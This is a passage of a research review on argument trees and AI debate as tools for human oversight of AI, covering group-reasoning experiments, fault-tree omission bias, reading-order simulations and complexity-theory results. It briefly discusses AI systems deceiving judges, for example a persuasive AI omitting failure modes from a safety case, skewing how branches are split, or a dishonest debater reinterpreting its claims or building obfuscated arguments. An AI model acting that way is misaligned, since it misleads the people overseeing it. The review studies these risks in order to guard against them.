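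A second task had more possible answers. Workers had to find the one word in a list of seven to ten that was related to a "positive" clue but to none of the "negative" clues. After discussion, average accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%. The test had only 12 workers and seven questions, and no comparison group received a second chance without discussion. Argument is also unusually helpful for this kind of puzzle because a good answer is often easy to recognise once someone explains it, which is not true of many questions that people would want AI systems to answer.

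Cicero's designers first tried a layout with separate columns for pros and cons, but users in pilot tests found it cumbersome and unintuitive, so the designers replaced it with an ordinary chat. They kept structure in the training and instructions. Workers learned to recognise good justifications and had to pass a test before they could take part. For the task about where people lived, the designers reorganised the instructions into five named rules that were easy to cite, and workers cited them in 70% of discussions. Citing a rule did not make a pair significantly more likely to agree on the right answer, but the training may have improved the arguments in other ways.

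A discussion took 225 seconds of a worker's time on average, compared with 14 seconds to read and respond to a pre-written argument. This makes it hard to tell whether the gain in accuracy came from workers replying to each other's points or just from thinking about the question for longer. Workers who had taken part in discussions also did slightly better on new questions afterwards, but the difference was not statistically significant.

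### Combining answers from separate discussions

*Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) separated the effects of discussion and averaging more clearly. At a live event, 5,180 people estimated eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

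Averaging people's guesses reduces random error but not the bias they share. If people guess independently, the expected squared error of their average is the square of their shared bias plus the variance of their guesses divided by the number of people, so only the second term shrinks as the crowd grows. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* gives an example of shared bias. The crowd's average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, far below the correct answer of 134, presumably because most people could think of only the famous ones.

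Discussion did help. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of the initial guesses from all 1,400 people in the 280 groups with complete data. With 1,400 guesses, most of the remaining error should be shared bias, so the groups must have reduced some of it. Navajas and colleagues found that group answers were less biased than the average of their members' first guesses, although the statistical evidence for this was modest (p = 0.03).

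Having a second chance to answer explains little of the improvement. On the four questions that people did not discuss, averaging their second guesses reduced the error by less than 3%. The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' first guesses, such as taking the median or giving more weight to confident people. In a laboratory follow-up with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their decisions. People don't always know how they reached a decision, but their account fits the other results.

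However, one group's answer was no more accurate than the average of its five members' first guesses, and two groups' answers were no better than the average of ten. Discussion beat averaging only when the researchers combined the answers of three or more groups. Discussion made answers within a group more alike but increased the differences between groups, so separate groups tended to make different mistakes, which averaging could cancel out. When the researchers averaged people's final guesses, the error was 26% lower if each person came from a different group.

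This is a reason to be careful with a single shared argument map, which effectively puts everyone in the same group. Several small groups could instead build separate maps and compare their conclusions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses panels of three or four people to judge AI debates. It cites Navajas and colleagues among its evidence that small groups can be effective.

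The results may not carry over to more complicated questions. Numerical guesses are easy to average, and a minute is long enough to share a useful fact about the Eiffel Tower but not to examine a long argument. Stafford finds the results compelling but would like another team to replicate them.

### Competing hypotheses and lessons in argument mapping

Intelligence agencies already use a more rigid method, the analysis of competing hypotheses. An analyst lists possible explanations along one side of a table and pieces of evidence along the other, then marks how well each piece fits each explanation. The aim is to reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. The work increases quickly. Five explanations and 20 pieces of evidence require 100 judgements. The table also lists each piece of evidence separately, so an analyst could easily count two reports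 from the same informant as independent.

The method appears in official US and British handbooks for analysts. Dhami et al. (2019) find its popularity surprising because so few researchers had tested whether it works. They say the earlier experiments were vague about which features of the method were being tested. Those experiments induced confirmation bias and then tested whether the method reduced it. Reducing this bias does not necessarily make people more accurate, because an analyst whose first idea was correct could do worse after giving more weight to the alternatives.

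Classroom studies test whether argument mapping makes people better at reasoning in general. A 2007 meta-analysis by Alvarez Ortiz, cited by Korb and colleagues, found that a one-semester university course using argument mapping raised students' critical thinking scores by about 0.6 standard deviations at best, compared with other courses. This is a substantial gain, but the students also got a semester of practice and feedback. The result doesn't show that someone reading a finished map for the first time will judge its root claim more accurately.

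Selection is another concern when students choose their own courses. *Does studying philosophy make people better thinkers* reviews the evidence on philosophy teaching more broadly and finds it weak, mixed and inconclusive. Much of the data cannot separate the effect of the teaching from differences between students who choose philosophy and those who don't. A study of argument mapping needs random assignment, or at least very similar groups, to avoid the same problem.

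### Does accuracy rise with structure?

The table lists the group methods and TRACE roughly from the least structure to the most.

| Method | Structure imposed | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group estimates | One minute of free discussion | 1,400 initial guesses | 49% less error when averaging four groups |
| Cicero | Free chat between trained pairs | One pre-written argument | Accuracy up 16.7 points, against 6.8 |
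| SWARM | Shared drafts, chat and ratings | Analysts' normal methods | Reasoning better by 1.37 standard deviations |
| TRACE | Flexible process | Fixed steps, or no aid | Best reasoning with the flexible process |
| BARD | Six steps and a Bayesian network | Individuals with office software | Scores higher by 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations |

BARD has the most structure and the largest effects, but that doesn't mean accuracy keeps rising with structure. An effect size also depends on the comparison group. BARD's teams were compared with untrained or lightly trained individuals on problems that suited its software, while SWARM was compared with professional analysts using the methods they knew.

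Comparisons within a single study are more useful. TRACE's flexible process beat fixed steps, and free discussion in Cicero beat a more limited exchange of arguments. Both results suggest that extra constraints can be harmful, although neither study compared several levels of structure with everything else held equal. But individuals using BARD did better than those without it on problems that require careful calculation.

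One plausible explanation is that structure helps when it takes over a step that people do badly, such as updating several linked probabilities. It is less useful, and may be a nuisance, when it makes people label or arrange points that they could discuss well in ordinary language. If so, the best amount of structure depends on the task. An argument tree with pros and cons sets out the reasons but, unlike a Bayesian network, leaves people to weigh them. These experiments therefore give only indirect support for using such trees to improve accuracy.

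More demanding methods also lose more users. In IARPA's abandoned test, dropout during training was roughly proportional to its length. In the BARD experiment, 29% of the BARD group left during training, compared with 12% of the control group, whose training was at most half as long. About half of each group had left by the end. The people who stayed probably felt more competent than those who left, which could have raised the scores in both groups.

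Korb and colleagues were not very worried by this, because IARPA intended to offer the software only to analysts who wanted to use it. That is reasonable for a specialist tool. But when AI systems produce huge amounts of work, most of it could go unchecked if few people are willing to learn the method.

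## Experiments on how a tree's shape and order steer its readers

A reader can judge every claim in an argument tree correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the tree leaves something out, like the cables in the bridge example. Decades before anyone proposed argument trees for AI oversight, psychologists were studying whether people notice such gaps in fault trees, which are diagrams that break a failure down into its possible causes. Engineers draw fault trees to estimate the risks of systems such as nuclear reactors, and they have to decide which branches to include.

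### Missing causes in a fault tree

*Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, describes an experiment the three published in 1978 about cars that fail to start. One group of college students saw a tree with six named causes (the battery, the fuel system, the starting system, the ignition, other engine problems and mischief) and a seventh branch for "all other problems". The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Two more groups saw trees with only three of the named causes, plus the "all other problems" branch. The instructions told everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover every possibility.

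Students who saw the full tree assigned 7.8% to "all other problems". One of the shorter trees left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. Students who saw it should have added the shares for those causes to "all other problems", for a total of 46.8%. Instead, they assigned it only around 15% and gave much more weight to the three causes they could see.

The 46.8% comes from other students' estimates, and nobody checked it against repair records. The experiment therefore shows that people's answers depend on the tree, but not that answers based on the full tree were right.

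Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience on average were almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. They must have known that ignition systems fail, but they didn't use this knowledge when the diagram left out the ignition system.

In a follow-up study, people who saw a shorter tree also thought cars were less likely overall to fail to start. This result matters most for argument trees because it concerns the statement at the top. If an AI system wrote a safety case that left out some of the ways its plan could fail, readers might well conclude the plan was safer, even if they could have named the missing dangers themselves.

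Argument trees differ from fault trees in ways that could ease or worsen the problem. The students had to divide 100 failures among the branches, so assigning more to the battery left fewer for other causes. Pros and cons don't have to share a fixed total. On the other hand, the fault tree had a branch to remind people about other causes, and the argument trees on sites like Kialo have no equivalent.

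### Unpacking and equal shares

Support theory, an influential explanation developed by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, holds that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. In *Support Theory* (1994), they report that a possibility seems more likely when someone unpacks it into specific cases, and less likely when someone unpacks the alternatives.

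In the theory, each description has a level of support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. A description's judged probability is its support divided by the total support for all the descriptions. Suppose that, on the full car tree, the battery, fuel and engine branches have a combined support of 53, the three branches that the shorter tree omits have 39, and "all other problems" has 8. The omitted branches and "all other problems" then get 47% between them. On the shorter tree, the vague phrase "all other problems" has to cover the omitted branches too. If it brings so little to mind that its support is only 10, its judged probability will be 10 ÷ (53 + 10), or 16%, which is close to what the students said.

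In 2005, Craig Fox and Robert Clemen proposed a different mechanism, called partition dependence. On their account, people start by giving each branch an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. Suppose your knowledge of cars suggests that the battery causes 10% of failures, and you settle halfway between that figure and an equal share. If the only branches are "battery" and "everything else", an equal share is 50%, so you will say 30%. With five branches, an equal share is 20%, so you will say 15%.

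A pull toward equal shares probably doesn't fully explain the car experiment. An equal share was 14.3% on the full tree and 25% on the shorter one. Students with the full tree gave "all other problems" only 7.8%, so if the equal share had the same weight for every branch, that weight was at most 55% (7.8 ÷ 14.3). Even at 55%, replacing four branches with one would reduce the expected figure from 46.8% to about 29%, roughly twice what students with the shorter tree gave. Something else must have made them neglect that branch, and support theory offers a plausible reason.

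*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three other possible explanations: availability, ambiguity and credibility. Under availability, the missing causes may not come to mind. Under ambiguity, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and count an ignition fault as a battery problem. Under credibility, they may assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important. That assumption is reasonable for a tree drawn by a competent engineer, but dangerous for one from an AI system that gains by persuading the reader.

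Support theory and partition dependence suggest different remedies. If a vague label brings too few possibilities to mind, adding examples to it should help, as in "all other problems, including ignition faults". If readers drift towards giving each branch an equal share, the number of branches matters even when they have every possibility in mind, so the examples would need their own branches.

On both accounts, whoever builds a tree can also mislead readers without saying anything false. Someone who wants the bridge to reopen could split the reasons to think it's safe into six branches and put all the possible defects into one.

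### Early votes and visible estimates

Even when many people write a tree and no single person chooses its branches, the first contributions may have too much influence. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor tested whether early votes influence later ones in an experiment published in 2013. They randomly gave more than 100,000 new comments on a news discussion website a positive vote, a negative vote or no vote. A fake positive vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote for the comment and raised its final rating by 25% on average. Because the researchers assigned the votes at random, the comments' quality can't explain the difference.

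Other users tended to correct negative votes with positive ones, and the comments ended up with about the same ratings as those left alone. People seem to have been more willing to raise the rating of a comment that looked underrated than to lower the rating of one that looked overrated. If argument maps work the same way, criticism from later readers will help unfairly rejected claims more than it hurts unfairly popular ones.

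Muchnik and colleagues measured ratings, so their results don't show that anyone changed their mind about the news. But many sites use ratings to decide which comments appear first, so an early vote could also affect what people read. Kialo guards against some of this by having users vote near the end of a discussion and hiding earlier votes on a claim until they have cast their own (Young, Joglekar and colleagues, 2021, *Ranking comment sorting policies in online debates*).

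Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) studied a similar effect on factual estimates. They asked 144 people questions with known numerical answers and let them revise their estimates over several rounds. Among those who could see what others had said, estimates moved closer together, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate. These participants also became more confident, presumably because they took agreement as a sign that they were right.

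This seems to conflict with the experiment by Navajas and colleagues, in which short discussions made groups more accurate. The results probably differ because Lorenz's participants saw only other people's numbers, whereas Navajas's could give reasons. An argument map also provides reasons, so it may avoid most of this problem. But if it also displays ratings, some readers will copy them without reading the reasons.

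### Reading part of a Kialo debate

Few people read a large debate to the end, so the order of its claims can decide which arguments they see. Young and colleagues simulated readers who stop early, and compared the claims these readers would accept with those they would accept after seeing the whole tree.

Take a small debate about the bridge, with its claims in the order people posted them:

1. The bridge is safe to reopen.
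2. It passed a load test. (This supports claim 1.)
3. The test used the heaviest lorries allowed. (This supports claim 2.)
4. The sensors in the test were faulty. (This attacks claim 2.)
5. The manufacturer has recalled those sensors. (This supports claim 4.)

A reader who stops after claim 3 has seen no objections and accepts all three claims. Under the simulation's rules, only claims 3, 4 and 5 survive the full debate. The reader's list and this one share one claim out of five distinct claims, an overlap of 0.2. If the site had shown claim 4 before claim 3, a reader who stopped at the same point would have accepted only claim 4, an overlap of 0.33.

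Young and colleagues ran this procedure on 4,365 trees from Kialo, averaging about 29 claims each. Simulated readers who saw five claims had an average overlap of 0.17 when they read the oldest claims first, jumping between threads. The overlap rose to 0.20 when they followed each thread to its end before starting another, and to 0.22 when they also read the highest-rated replies first within each thread. These differences are statistically clear but small. All the overlaps are low partly because five claims can't include many of the survivors in a tree of 29.

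The simulation's rules also, in effect, require all of a claim's supporting claims to hold, which is far too strict for most debates. In the bridge debate, the faulty sensors defeat the load test, and this also defeats the claim that the bridge is safe. The same would happen even if that claim had ten other good reasons in its favour. Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues (2024), in *Reassessing the Impact of Reading Behaviour in Online Debates*, point out the related problem that one objection can defeat a claim however many arguments support it.

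A claim with no replies automatically counts as sound under these rules, which gives great power to whoever posts last. An unanswered objection defeats the thesis, a reply to the objection restores it, and a reply to that defeats it again. Boschi, Young and colleagues (2019), in *Who has the last word?*, analysed how this affects someone who reads only part of a tree. In idealised trees where most replies are supportive, the claims near the top, which people usually read first, are the least likely to survive, because they have the most replies beneath them and so the most chances for a successful attack. In those where most replies are attacks, a claim's chances rise and fall from one level to the next. Real Kialo trees fit these patterns less closely, and the surviving claims were mostly at the ends of branches.

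Thieyre and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing verdicts with scores between 0 and 1, which start from Kialo users' votes and change with the scores of the replies. Late replies then have much less effect. Under one of their three formulas, a thesis that starts at 0.5 falls to 0.25 after one objection, recovers to 0.375 when someone objects to that objection, and falls only to about 0.31 when someone objects to the second objection.

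The researchers tested seven ways of reading on data from 2,959 debates. They measured how quickly a reader's scores for the thesis and its direct replies (just under nine claims on average) approached the scores from the full tree. Reading the tree level by level, alternating between the highest-rated pros and cons, worked best. In the typical debate, a reader could put these central claims in the right order after reading 17% of the tree under the most favourable formula and 50% under the least favourable.

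Level-by-level reading has an advantage here because it reaches the central claims first. When Thieyre and colleagues gave every claim in the tree equal weight, following threads to the end worked best, as Young and colleagues also found. A site's designers therefore have to decide what they want readers to get right. For AI oversight this would usually be the root claim, which favours reading level by level and seeing a mix of pros and cons.

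Reading the oldest claims first was the worst method for judging the central claims. About a tenth of the way through a debate, 62% of the claims such a reader had added were supportive, compared with 54% for the best method. Under one formula, the reader's scores got worse before they improved. Thieyre and colleagues suspect this is because the person who starts a debate tends to favour the thesis and also writes many of the first claims.

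That would be a real effect of early framing on readers who stop early. However, the finished trees were fairly balanced, with pros outnumbering cons by only 3% of all claims in the median debate. This suggests that later contributors added much of what the creator had left out. Their additions may still have gone under branches the creator chose, and a tree with as many pros as cons can still lack important arguments.

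None of these simulations involved real readers. They also treat the full tree as the correct answer, so no way of reading it is marked down for missing a cause that the tree leaves out. They can show how the view of someone who reads part of the tree differs from that of someone who reads all of it, but not whether either view is right.

### Readers prefer arguments they already agree with

Readers also bring their own opinions to a tree. In a study first released in 2024, Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann asked people how far they believed political claims such as "Abortions should be legal in the US", then showed them an argument for or against each one. Some arguments gave good evidence, while others relied on fallacies such as circular reasoning or an appeal to popularity. People rated the good arguments higher, but they also rated arguments higher when they agreed with them, and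 the effect of belief was about 2.5 times as large as the effect of quality.

Two follow-up experiments also found that people's beliefs affected their ratings more than argument quality did, but by a smaller margin. Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority*, had 152 Americans rate 75-word arguments on a six-point scale. Ratings rose by 1.95 points from the strongest disagreement with an argument's conclusion to the strongest agreement. Good arguments scored 1.45 points higher than the worst kind, which relied on a public figure's endorsement. Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 112 people that also tested whether memory could explain the influence of belief. They found effects of 1.2 points for belief and 0.68 for quality.

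These ratios partly reflect how the experiments were designed. The belief effect compares people at opposite ends of the scale, and the quality effect depends on how bad the researchers made the bad arguments. In the 2024 experiment, someone who strongly agreed with a conclusion rated the argument only about one point higher than someone with no opinion did, which is less than the 1.45-point effect of quality. In the original experiment, belief would still have a slightly larger effect than quality on this comparison. Judges of technical AI work may have weaker opinions about it than Americans have about abortion, and if so, argument quality should matter more to them.

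It is sometimes rational to be influenced by what you already believe. If you have good reason to think a claim is false, you should suspect that an argument for it contains a mistake, even if you can't find one. But the participants in the 2025 experiment were supposed to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, not whether the conclusion was true.

The distinction is especially important in a tree, because a reader can count the same opinion many times. Suppose you think the odds are 2 to 1 that the bridge is safe, and then read five pieces of evidence that favour neither side. You should still think the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. If your opinion leads you to treat each piece as favouring safety by 1.5 to 1, you will finish with odds of about 15 to 1, or 94%. Splitting the argument into more pieces would make this error worse, unless each piece were so narrow or unfamiliar that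 you couldn't tell which side it helped.

A tree might do better at exposing another kind of error, evidence that contradicts the argument's own conclusion. The 2024 experiment included arguments that placed such evidence between two passages in favour. People rated these lower than good arguments but higher than appeals to authority. Deans-Browne and colleagues suggest that readers overlooked the contradiction because the evidence around it was strong. On an argument map, the contradictory evidence would have to appear as a con, where it should be harder to miss.

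*How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation* (Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect of belief among 840 British adults who read arguments about immigration. Replacing the human reader with an AI model wouldn't necessarily help. *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports that AI models scored bare assertions that matched their training above well-made counter-arguments, even when instructed to judge only the rhetoric.

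### What an opponent can correct

Supporters of debate can fairly reply that nobody in the fault-tree experiment had a reason to point out the missing branches, whereas an opponent in a debate who knows about the cables can mention them. The results suggest that this would work. Students who saw the starting system, ignition and mischief branches gave them a total of 39%, so people take a cause seriously when they are shown it. The results also suggest that expert judges are no substitute for an opponent, since the mechanics knew about the missing causes and still underestimated them.

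But this can happen only if the opponent knows about the missing branch, and two copies of the same AI system may share blind spots. The opponent also has to gain by mentioning the branch. In Irving and colleagues' debate over Alaska and Bali, neither side has any reason to say that the traveller can't afford either trip, because that wouldn't help either destination beat the other. A judge choosing between two flawed safety plans could face the same problem.

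The rules must also allow the opponent to bring up a missing branch. Under cross-examination, the opponent can only point to steps the author has written. One remedy would be to require the author to include the sub-claim "nothing else could make this bridge unsafe", which the opponent could then challenge by naming the cables. A judge would find that sub-claim hard to verify alone, but one counterexample would refute it.

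An opponent helps less against the effects of splitting and lumping. If one side divides its case into six branches, the other can explain that they all make the same point, or divide its own case into six. The second response might offset the advantage, but it could also leave the reader with two needlessly large trees and no better idea of which side is right. An explicit aggregation rule should help more, because the reader no longer has to form an overall impression from the number of branches. It would not remove the problem completely, since wording can still affect how the reader judges each sub-claim.

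The system's designers can limit the influence of votes and order more easily than an opponent can. They can hide ratings until a reader has decided, and alternate pros and cons so that a late objection doesn't land at the bottom of the page. Without such measures, an opponent's new branch may do little, because someone who reads only the first five claims might never reach it.

Prior beliefs are harder to overcome. The opponent can supply a better argument, but a reader who dislikes its conclusion will probably underrate it. An argument can still change a reader's opinion despite a low rating. In an experiment by Seana Coulson and co-authors, people also rated political arguments according to what they already believed, but they changed their opinions in response to the evidence and did not become more polarised. An opponent may therefore need more evidence to persuade a hostile judge, which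 is a particular problem in a short debate. Experiments with AI debates have since measured judges' prior beliefs directly.

The bias most likely to persist is overlooking omissions that nobody points out. An incomplete tree can look as tidy as a complete one, and people who judged claim trees in later experiments also overlooked missing evidence. Warnings may not help much, since the students neglected the "all other problems" branch even though their instructions drew attention to it. A more promising approach would be for judges to write down what could make the root claim false before they see the tree, much as BARD's users had to publish their own attempt before seeing anyone else's. The mechanics would probably have listed the ignition. But judges can only list what they already know, so an AI system that knows more could still leave out a danger they have never heard of.

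## Theory: why checking one branch could be enough

In a debate about the bridge, an opponent can bring up the missing cables, but the judge still hears only a tiny part of the possible arguments. If debaters have ten sensible options at every turn, a debate of six statements can go a million different ways, and the judge sees only one. Irving and colleagues argued in 2018 that one debate can be enough if both debaters play well.

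### One path through the tree

An amateur Go player can't tell whether a champion's opening move is good, because that depends on an enormous tree of possible replies. But the amateur can watch two equally strong players finish the game, then count the score. If the opening move was a mistake, the opponent would have tried to exploit it. One game between strong players is therefore evidence about the whole tree, including the branches they never played.

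The holiday debate between Alice and Bob works the same way, and two rules keep it to a single line of argument. A debater has to refute only one of the opponent's points, and a debater who changes position loses. If Bob proposes Bali and Alice switches from Alaska to Hawaii, Bob wins. Irving and colleagues admit that the second rule would be unnatural for people, who learn from each other as they talk.

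One of their examples, counting prime numbers, shows why a single path can be enough. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. The judge asks how many of them are below 512. The true figures are 97 in the lower half and 75 in the upper half, but Alice's two figures have to add up to 173, so at least one must be wrong. Bob points to a wrong one, and Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. After ten rounds only one number is left, perhaps 1,023, and Alice has to claim it is prime. The judge finds that it is divisible by 3, and Bob wins. If Alice had said 172 and answered honestly throughout, Bob would have had no false figure to point to.

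The judge does some simple addition and tests one number. Testing a number at random would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the error, so the method relies almost entirely on Bob to locate it. If he had pointed to the half that Alice counted correctly, the final test would have found nothing wrong, and she would have won with a false total. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, an essay on this kind of theory, also distinguishes between a guarantee that the answer is right if the AI systems play optimally and a person being able to verify it.

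### What the judge can decide in theory

To find out how far debate could extend a judge's abilities, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time. Its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists roughly define "fast" this way.

Without help, the program can settle only questions it can answer itself. If an adviser can propose a solution, the program can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, as with a large sudoku. If an opponent can then reply, it can settle whether some proposal survives every possible reply. Each extra turn adds another layer of proposal or reply to the questions it can settle. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the program can settle every problem in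 a class called PSPACE.

PSPACE contains all the problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. Examples include perfect play in Go, provided the number of turns is suitably limited, and counting the primes with up to 100 digits. No computer could test all 10¹⁰⁰ numbers one by one, but Alice and Bob would narrow the range to a single number after halving it about 330 times.

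The proof uses the fact that every PSPACE problem is equivalent to asking whether the first player can force a win in some game of reasonable length, where a fast program can tell who has won. Alice and Bob play that game, and if both play perfectly, the first player wins exactly when the answer is yes.

Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, and they don't expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They use it to argue that a weak judge need not limit what debate can do. In principle, the only limits would be the debaters' abilities and the developers' ability to train them.

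The second debater lets the theory cover questions that depend partly on what people think. A theorem from around 1990 showed that a single untrusted adviser can convince a fast judge of the answer to any PSPACE problem. But Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, explain that such results require a precise mathematical description of the whole computation, and nobody has one for human judgement. Theorists therefore model a person as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Unlike the single-adviser theorem, the PSPACE result for debate still holds when some of the steps consult an oracle.

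### How little the judge has to read

A judge in these debates might still have to read a long transcript. Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out how much of it the judge needs to read. They define a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that a judge must read, from the transcript or the facts of the case, to be sure of the right verdict. The honest debater must be able to force that verdict whatever the other debater does. The measure counts only what the judge reads, so the transcript can be any length.

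A circuit represents a problem as a network of gates that each combine two true-or-false values into one. An AND gate gives "true" if both inputs are true, and an OR gate gives "true" if at least one is. An argument tree is a circuit of this kind if its aggregation rules are "all must hold" and "at least one must hold".

Suppose the bridge is safe to reopen if its steel is sound and its load is acceptable. The steel is sound if it never cracked or if engineers repaired the cracks. The load is acceptable if the bridge passed its test or if the council has banned heavy lorries. In fact the bridge failed the test and there is no ban. Alice says it is unsafe and Bob says it is safe.

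They start at the top, which is an AND gate. Alice has to point to an input that she says is false, and she picks the load. The load is an OR gate, so Bob has to point to an input that he says is true. Both inputs are false, so he bluffs and picks the ban. The judge checks for a ban, finds none and rules for Alice. At every turn in this game, the honest debater has a good move available and the liar has none.

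The judge reads one bit for each level of the circuit and one for the fact at the bottom. For a balanced tree with ten levels and 1,024 facts, the judge therefore reads 11 bits. The method is much less efficient for long chains of reasoning. A circuit with a million gates might have 1,000 levels, and the judge would then read up to 1,001 bits.

Cross-examination avoids this problem. Alice writes down the value of every gate in the circuit. Bob then either accepts her work or names one gate whose value doesn't follow from its two inputs. If her final answer is wrong, at least one such gate must exist. The facts at the bottom are fixed and the judge can look them up, so if every gate's value followed from its inputs, the final answer would be right.

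For a circuit of 1,024 gates, Alice writes 1,024 values. Bob needs 10 bits to name a gate, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The judge reads those 10 bits, the value Alice gave for that gate, and the values of its two inputs, for a total of 13 bits. In general, the judge needs at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of gates. Doubling the circuit adds only one bit, and a circuit of a million gates needs 23 bits, however many levels it has.

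Bits are a poor measure of human effort, though. Ten of the 13 bits only locate a gate, and the judge's main work is checking it. That is trivial in a circuit, but the equivalent step in a research project might be deciding whether an experiment supports a conclusion, which could take a specialist all day. The judge also has to know how the gates are connected to find the right two inputs. Most of the remaining work falls on Alice, who writes everything out, and Bob, who checks it.

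It is important that Alice commits before Bob chooses a gate. An early experiment by Irving and colleagues suggests how much this can matter. Two software debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a software judge, up to a total of six. The honest debater won 74% of games when any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for the liar, and 89% when the liar had to name a particular digit at the start.

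In *Writeup*, an account of their 2019 work at OpenAI, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues used the term "cross-examination" for a different rule with a similar purpose. They had noticed that dishonest debaters would reinterpret their own words whenever someone challenged them. Under the new rule, a debater could question copies of the opponent from an earlier point in the debate. The copies couldn't communicate, so a liar had to work out every detail in advance or risk contradicting itself.

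### The main theorem and the lower bound

Brown-Cohen and colleagues then applied cross-examination to the judge's own reasoning. In a PSPACE debate, a polynomial-time program reads the transcript and decides who won. Alice can write out every step of that program's calculation, and Bob can point to a faulty one. The real judge checks only that step. The calculation has a polynomial number of steps, so naming one takes O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the input.

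They also proved the converse, that debate can't solve anything beyond this class if the judge reads so little. Together, the two results form their main theorem:

PSPACE/poly = {f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n)}

Here DQC(f) is the debate query complexity of a problem f, and O(log n) means "at most a constant multiple of log n". PSPACE/poly is slightly broader than PSPACE because it also gives the solver a limited amount of extra information that depends only on the length of the input.

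If every one of the n input bits can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log n bits. Each bit's value can send the judge to one of two bits next, so a judge limited to ten reads can reach at most 1,023 different bits across all possible inputs. With more input bits than that, at least one would never be read, and changing it could change the right answer without the judge noticing. The 11 bits read for the balanced tree with 1,024 facts are therefore the fewest possible. Even a judge who chooses at random what to read and may be wrong a third of the time needs at least log n − 3 bits.

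The paper concludes that about 20 bits are enough for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That claim is too strong, because 20 bits is the minimum for a problem that depends on the whole input. If the judging program needed n² gates for an n-bit input, the method would use up to 43 bits, and with n³ gates it would use up to 63. Both numbers are still tiny compared with a million, so the practical conclusion hardly changes.

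### Who has to find the decomposition

All of this assumes that somebody has a suitable circuit or tree. The factored cognition hypothesis is the idea that people can handle any task by splitting it into pieces small enough for a person. In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has a tree in which a person can check each claim at the bottom and each step from the sub-claims to the claim above. In the strong version, a person can also find the tree.

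One of the physics puzzles that Barnes and colleagues used shows how checking an answer can be easier than finding it. An ice cube with a large air bubble in it floats in a glass of water. Does the water level change when the ice melts? Many people wouldn't know where to start. But suppose an AI system splits the answer into three claims: floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, the ice weighs the same after it melts, and the air in the bubble weighs almost nothing. With a little help, most people could check these claims and see that the level stays the same, even if they would never have come up with the claims themselves.

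Amplification needs the strong version, because a person chooses the sub-questions during training. Debate can work with the weak version if the AI systems can find the tree. An honest Alice gives the right answer and the first level of its tree. Bob has to dispute one of the claims at that level, and Alice then shows the next level of that branch. They repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check, and Alice wins. This works only if the tree is shallow enough for them to reach the bottom before the debate ends.

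*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes debate and amplification as closely related, and Irving and colleagues think both could solve similar problems in theory. But debate can be much shorter. To choose the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing them in pairs, amplification needs ten levels of sub-questions. Debate needs only two statements, because one debater names the best destination and the other fails to name a better one. Irving and colleagues add that amplification could match debate if developers trained the question-asking model to expose errors in the answers.

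The gap between the two versions of the hypothesis might also be smaller than it looks. A person with enough helpers could try every possible way of splitting a question and keep one that works. Amplification aims to imitate huge numbers of helpers, since a tree that splits in two at each of 100 levels has about 10³⁰ questions. But people usually get better at dividing up a problem as they learn about it, and helpers who each see one small piece for a few minutes have little chance to improve. So debate seems more likely to work on hard questions, though it requires more from the AI systems that people are trying to supervise.

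### What the proofs assume

The proofs assume that the debaters can find any flaw. Both the 2018 and 2026 results give them unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* set out to relax the computing assumption, because the original framework could require the honest debater to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. Even with limits on computing power, debate fails if Alice can produce an obfuscated argument, a false argument with so many plausible steps that neither side can find the flaw.

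The debaters also need the right incentives. Chen, Kalai and Xi are particularly concerned that one of the two has to be truthful, which developers can't take for granted. Using the same model for both sides makes them equally capable, but doesn't make either honest. Irving and colleagues hope that training will make them honest, because a liar should lose to an opponent who exposes the lie. They also warn that both debaters could learn to be honest and then forget how to spot lies because they no longer meet any, so that the first one to start lying again would win.

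A second assumption, which may be less demanding than it sounds, is that the judge is always right about the final step. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a branch of mathematics the judge has never studied. The debaters might disagree only about whether one statement follows from three others that they both accept. A judge could often see that it does without understanding all the terms. Alice also can't keep moving her objection from line to line, because she had to say at the start where the first mistake was. Still, Irving and colleagues expected readers to feel uneasy about this example, and real judges make mistakes.

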